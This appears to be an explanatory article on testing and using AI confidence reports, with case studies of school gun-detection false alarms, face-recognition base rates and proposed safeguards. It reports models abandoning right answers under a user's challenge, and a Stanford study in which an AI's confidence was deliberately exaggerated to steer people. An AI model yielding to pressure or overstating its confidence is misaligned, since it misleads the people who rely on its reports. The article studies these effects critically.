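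4. Challenge right and wrong answers with the same wording. Include bare doubt, a flat contradiction and an argument without social pressure, as in *Who Flips?* (2026). If there are several challenges in one conversation, vary their order. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses all six orders of three challenges.
5. If a challenge cites a source, keep its content fixed while changing the source. Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, found that MedGemma gave a senior radiologist's note slightly more weight than a student's, while LLaVA-Med treated them alike.
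6. Count changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another. Divide each count by the number of first answers that were right or wrong, and compare these rates with those from steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions right. A challenge then changes 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones:

| First answer | Kept | Changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
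| Right | 720 | 180 |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 78% after the challenge, and three quarters of the changes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yet the challenge helps identify which first answers are more likely to be wrong. The answers that the model kept are right 95% of the time, while the first answers that it changed were right only 75% of the time. The user therefore does better to keep the first answer in both cases, but have someone check it if the model changed its answer. If the challenge had changed 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the answers that the model kept would still be right only 90% of the time, and the challenge would not have helped the user distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

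For ambiguous images without a reference label, the tester can compare how often the model changes its answer when challenged with how annotators split. If dermatologists split 60/40 on a lesion, a model that switches between "benign" and "malignant" may be reflecting real ambiguity. But if it reported 95% confidence before the challenge, that confidence was too high.

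## How operators shape and use the confidence report

Even a well-tested confidence report can mislead people once it is in use. In a school with a gun detector, one person chooses which cameras to connect, another sets the score that triggers an alert, and a third checks the flagged image. The police officers who then decide whether to draw their guns may know nothing about these steps.

### Cameras and thresholds

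Antioch High School in Nashville was using Omnilert's software, which searches security camera footage for guns, when a student with a pistol killed another student and then himself in January 2025. The software raised no alarm. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, Omnilert says the gun was never in view of a camera running the detector, in which case a lower alert threshold couldn't have helped. The company now recommends using the detector on every eligible camera. The absence of an alert means little unless the operator knows what the cameras running the detector cover.

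The threshold matters for the objects that the cameras do see. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, two University of Virginia researchers whose article appeared in Salon, point out that vendors or agencies often set it quietly, although it determines when police action begins. Suppose a district's cameras pick up 10,000 gun-like objects in a year, of which five are real guns:

| Threshold | Guns flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Chance that an alert is a real gun |
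| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 4 | 96 | 4% |
| 0.60 | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |

A message on a principal's phone is eight times as likely to be about a real gun at the higher setting as at the lower one, even though it could look the same at either.

Lowering the threshold finds one more gun and adds 899 false alarms. By the same reasoning as in Chow's rule, this is worthwhile if missing a gun is more than 899 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true if a false alarm takes a trained reviewer a few seconds, but it may not be if every false alarm brings armed police. Omnilert told a local television station that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome (WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). This policy is sensible as long as no alert can reach the police without passing the review.

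### How people respond to high and low confidence

The reviewer's decision can depend on the confidence shown beside the image. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

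The confidence label matched the answer on eight of the 20 puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, showing high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and medium on the other five. Advice with a matching label raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for advice with a misleading label.

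Fregosi and colleagues also report the odds of two kinds of mistake. A participant who was right at first might accept wrong advice, and one who was wrong at first might reject right advice. The percentages are approximate conversions of the published odds:

| AI's confidence | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.46 (32%) | 0.53 (35%) |
| Medium | 0.07 (7%) | 1.44 (59%) |
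| Low | 0.14 (12%) | 5.96 (86%) |

So people who had the wrong answer usually took right advice if its confidence was high, and hardly ever if its confidence was low.

The paper attributes both mistakes to miscalibration and suggests that participants may have sensed when the labels didn't fit. The data don't support the second claim. The misleading label was high confidence for wrong advice and low confidence for right advice, so comparing fitting with misleading labels is nearly the same as comparing high with low ones. Participants could have produced these results just by following confident advice and ignoring the rest. They rated advice with a fitting label slightly more useful than advice with a misleading one (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale), but the difference between high and low confidence was much larger (2.48 compared with 1.87).

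Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the differences in the table may come from the puzzles. This could explain why people accepted wrong advice less often at medium confidence than at low.

A study of radiology readers points the same way and adds two other influences, the reader's expertise and the quality of the explanation. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers evaluate 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model, and published the results in *Radiology* in August 2026. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* gives the main figures as odds ratios. The last column shows what each ratio would do to a probability of 50%:

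| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher model confidence | Reader uses the advice well | 3.82 | 79% |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader uses the advice well | 2.06 | 67% |
| Better written explanation | Reader rejects a right suggestion | 0.79 | 44% |
| Better written explanation | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 63% |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 35% |
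| Greater confidence of the reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 44% |

Expertise seems to have protected readers from wrong suggestions more than their own confidence did. However, the odds ratios of 0.54 and 0.80 may not be directly comparable, because each depends on what counts as one step on its scale.

A fluent explanation is a poor substitute for a confidence value because it can persuade readers whether or not the model's suggestion is right. In one case, the model wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, with an explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted it. In another, the model gave a good explanation for correctly identifying a fungal infection that three of five readers had missed, and all five then chose the right diagnosis.

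In the same study, GPT-5 got 76% of the cases right from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o, an older model, got 27% right from the images themselves. AuntMinnie attributes the improvement to the descriptions, but the model changed too, so the study can't separate the two effects. The descriptions also contain a radiologist's reading of the image, so a doctor who treats the model's answer as an independent opinion may count that reading twice.

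### When exaggerated confidence helps

Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou at Stanford found that people sometimes decide better when an AI overstates its confidence, as described in Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022). Groups of 50 people answered either/or questions about paintings, landmarks, sarcasm and census data, then saw the AI's advice with its confidence and could revise their answers. For about half the participants, the researchers exaggerated the confidence, for example by showing 80% instead of 70%. This raised final accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task.

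The AI was better at these tasks than the participants, but participants tended to ignore its advice when it was given at 60–70% confidence and act on it at 80–90%. Exaggerating the AI's confidence moved more of its advice into the range that people act on. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 60%, with independent errors. The AI is right and the person wrong on 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% of questions, and the reverse holds on 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. Someone who always switched to the AI's answer would gain 10 percentage points in accuracy, and someone who switched half the time would gain 5.

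This is compatible with the puzzle experiment. The Stanford researchers raised confidence in right and wrong advice alike, so the most confident advice was still the most likely to be right. Such exaggeration damages calibration but leaves discrimination mostly intact. The misleading labels in the puzzle experiment destroyed discrimination by reversing the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

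Exaggerating the AI's confidence would be risky on ambiguous inputs. If the AI's accuracy fell to 55% on them while the person's stayed at 60%, the AI would correct the person on 22% of questions and mislead them on 27%, so a person who always switched to the AI's answer would lose 5 percentage points of accuracy. An exaggerated number is also useless for setting thresholds or combining with other evidence. Zou and colleagues suggest exaggeration only for systems that work alongside a person.

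### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, as possibly holding a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Police officers later handcuffed him at gunpoint and found only the empty bag.

Two groups of people looked at the image before the police came. The first, Omnilert's own monitoring team, forwarded it to the school system because it closely resembled a gun, a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). The spokesperson said most people would still see a gun in it even knowing what the object was. Allen, whom police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

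The second review worked. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
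| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

By the end of this sequence, "possible gun, cancelled" had become "a suspicious person with a weapon". The later message contained neither a confidence value nor the result of the review.

A report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Only the safety officials were supposed to decide what to do, and the others received alerts for information. The principal opened the link in a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal reported noticing that text only after trying to reach safety staff and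 speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the grounds.

WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds that the inspector general found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The report found no racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be settled by a finding about software.

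In November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. Their complaint alleges that the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that the principal took a screenshot of the original alert and sent it to the school's police officer (International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*). It also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer says the principal overrode the alert's cancellation, but school officials have said she didn't know about it.

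Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it means little without a test record. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. If both rates held for the same alerts, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls.

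These figures don't prove that a 90% rating is wrong at least nine times in ten. The software may rarely give such a high rating, and an alert about a replica gun may not require the police. For the same reason, Matthews cautions against the lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. But anyone deciding whether to send armed officers would want to know how often earlier alerts with a similar rating turned out to be guns. Because guns are so rare among the objects cameras record, even a good detector will mostly flag harmless objects.

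After the incident, the county's school superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to signal an alert so that people could take a look (CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). That fairly describes the software and the first two minutes, but not the next seventeen minutes, when the alert bypassed the people whose job was to stop it.

### The clarinet in Florida

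At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, human review failed at an earlier stage. The school went into lockdown after software from ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, flagged a student carrying a clarinet. ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police. In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs writes that this human layer "apparently failed".

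The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, so the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the image would have been ambiguous to the reviewers as well as the software.

Reviewers can remove most false alarms, as Omnilert's did, but those that remain come from the images that look most like guns to people. The alert may also influence what the reviewer sees. Matthews notes that Omnilert's notifications can include an enlarged image with the suspected weapon highlighted. As with referred medical cases, new evidence helps more than a second look. Here, that evidence could be more footage, another camera angle or a call to someone at the scene.

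### Similarity scores in face recognition

In a face-recognition search, the operator submits a photograph of an unknown person and the system compares it with a database of known faces. A network turns each face into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score from how close the lists are. Some systems put this score on a scale that looks like a percentage. The chance that two photographs show the same person also depends on how many strangers would score as high and how likely the right person is to be in the database, so a score of 92 doesn't mean a 92% chance that they do.

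Suppose police search a database of one million people with a threshold that one stranger in 100,000 passes by chance. They will get about ten false matches on average. If the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database, and the search would find a culprit who is there 90% of the time, the expected number of true matches is 0.45. About 0.45 / 10.45 ≈ 4% of the matches would then be correct. With a database of ten million people and the same 50% chance, about 0.4% would be correct, even though the threshold and scores hadn't changed.

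Taking only the highest-scoring candidate doesn't solve the problem. If the culprit isn't in the database, the best match is always the wrong person, and a larger database tends to contain a more convincing false match.

The operator also chooses the photograph. A security video may offer dozens of frames, and cropping, brightening or sharpening one can produce a different list of candidates. An investigator who tries five frames before a plausible suspect appears has had five chances to find a lookalike. If a witness then says the suspect resembles the culprit, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search selected the suspect for that resemblance.

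In Salon, Lungu and Johnson describe how police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, at gunpoint after face-recognition software wrongly connected her with fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent five months in jail before her release on 24 December 2025. The article doesn't give the score, the threshold or the photograph, so we can't tell which of these choices contributed most. But evidence of where she was at the time of the crimes would have been independent of her face, unlike another comparison of photographs.

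### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Readers who write down an answer before seeing the AI's advice at least form an independent opinion, but it is less clear that this stops the advice from swaying them afterwards. Participants in the puzzle and Stanford experiments all answered first, and many still changed their minds. In the puzzle experiment, confident wrong advice overturned about a third of right answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first helped.

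The order makes the advice's effect measurable. Suppose a hospital's records show that AI advice corrected 80 wrong readings and overturned 30 right ones in 1,000 cases, a net gain of 50. If 200 of those cases were ambiguous, and they account for 15 of the corrections and 25 of the overturned readings, the advice caused a net loss of 10 on them. The hospital should then stop showing the advice on ambiguous cases or present it differently.

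**Running the model without the operator's view** has the best experimental support, because suggestions changed models' answers and confidence in the tests. But those tests used benchmarks and don't show that patients do better when doctors withhold their opinions. The operator should still pass on observations, since the radiologists' descriptions in the chest study probably helped GPT-5.

**Logging changes to thresholds and inputs.** The log should record who changed a threshold and when, which software version was running, and every photograph the operator tried, including those that gave no useful match. Without these records, nobody can tell later whether a rise in alerts came from more guns or a lower threshold. The case for logging rests on cases and common sense, not experiments. At Kenwood, investigators got no attendance logs, so they couldn't verify that administrators had received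 their in-person Omnilert training.

**A confidence rating should appear with its test record and the alert's current status.** A message to the police could state that the software rated the object at 90%, that fewer than one in 100 earlier alerts had required a police call, and that safety staff had cancelled this one at 7:06. The rating alone might have made matters worse, since people tend to follow confident advice even when it is wrong. Fregosi and colleagues recommend that systems also show how well calibrated their confidence is, but they didn't test whether people use that information well.

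An alert's status needs to update wherever the alert goes, so people should share a link to the live alert rather than a screenshot, which can't show a later cancellation. The inspector general recommended using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and training staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations, but their effect on false alarms is still unknown. A stricter rule would require dispatchers to check the alert's current status with the safety office before sending armed officers. This would slightly delay the response to a real gun, so a district should time the check in drills before relying on it.
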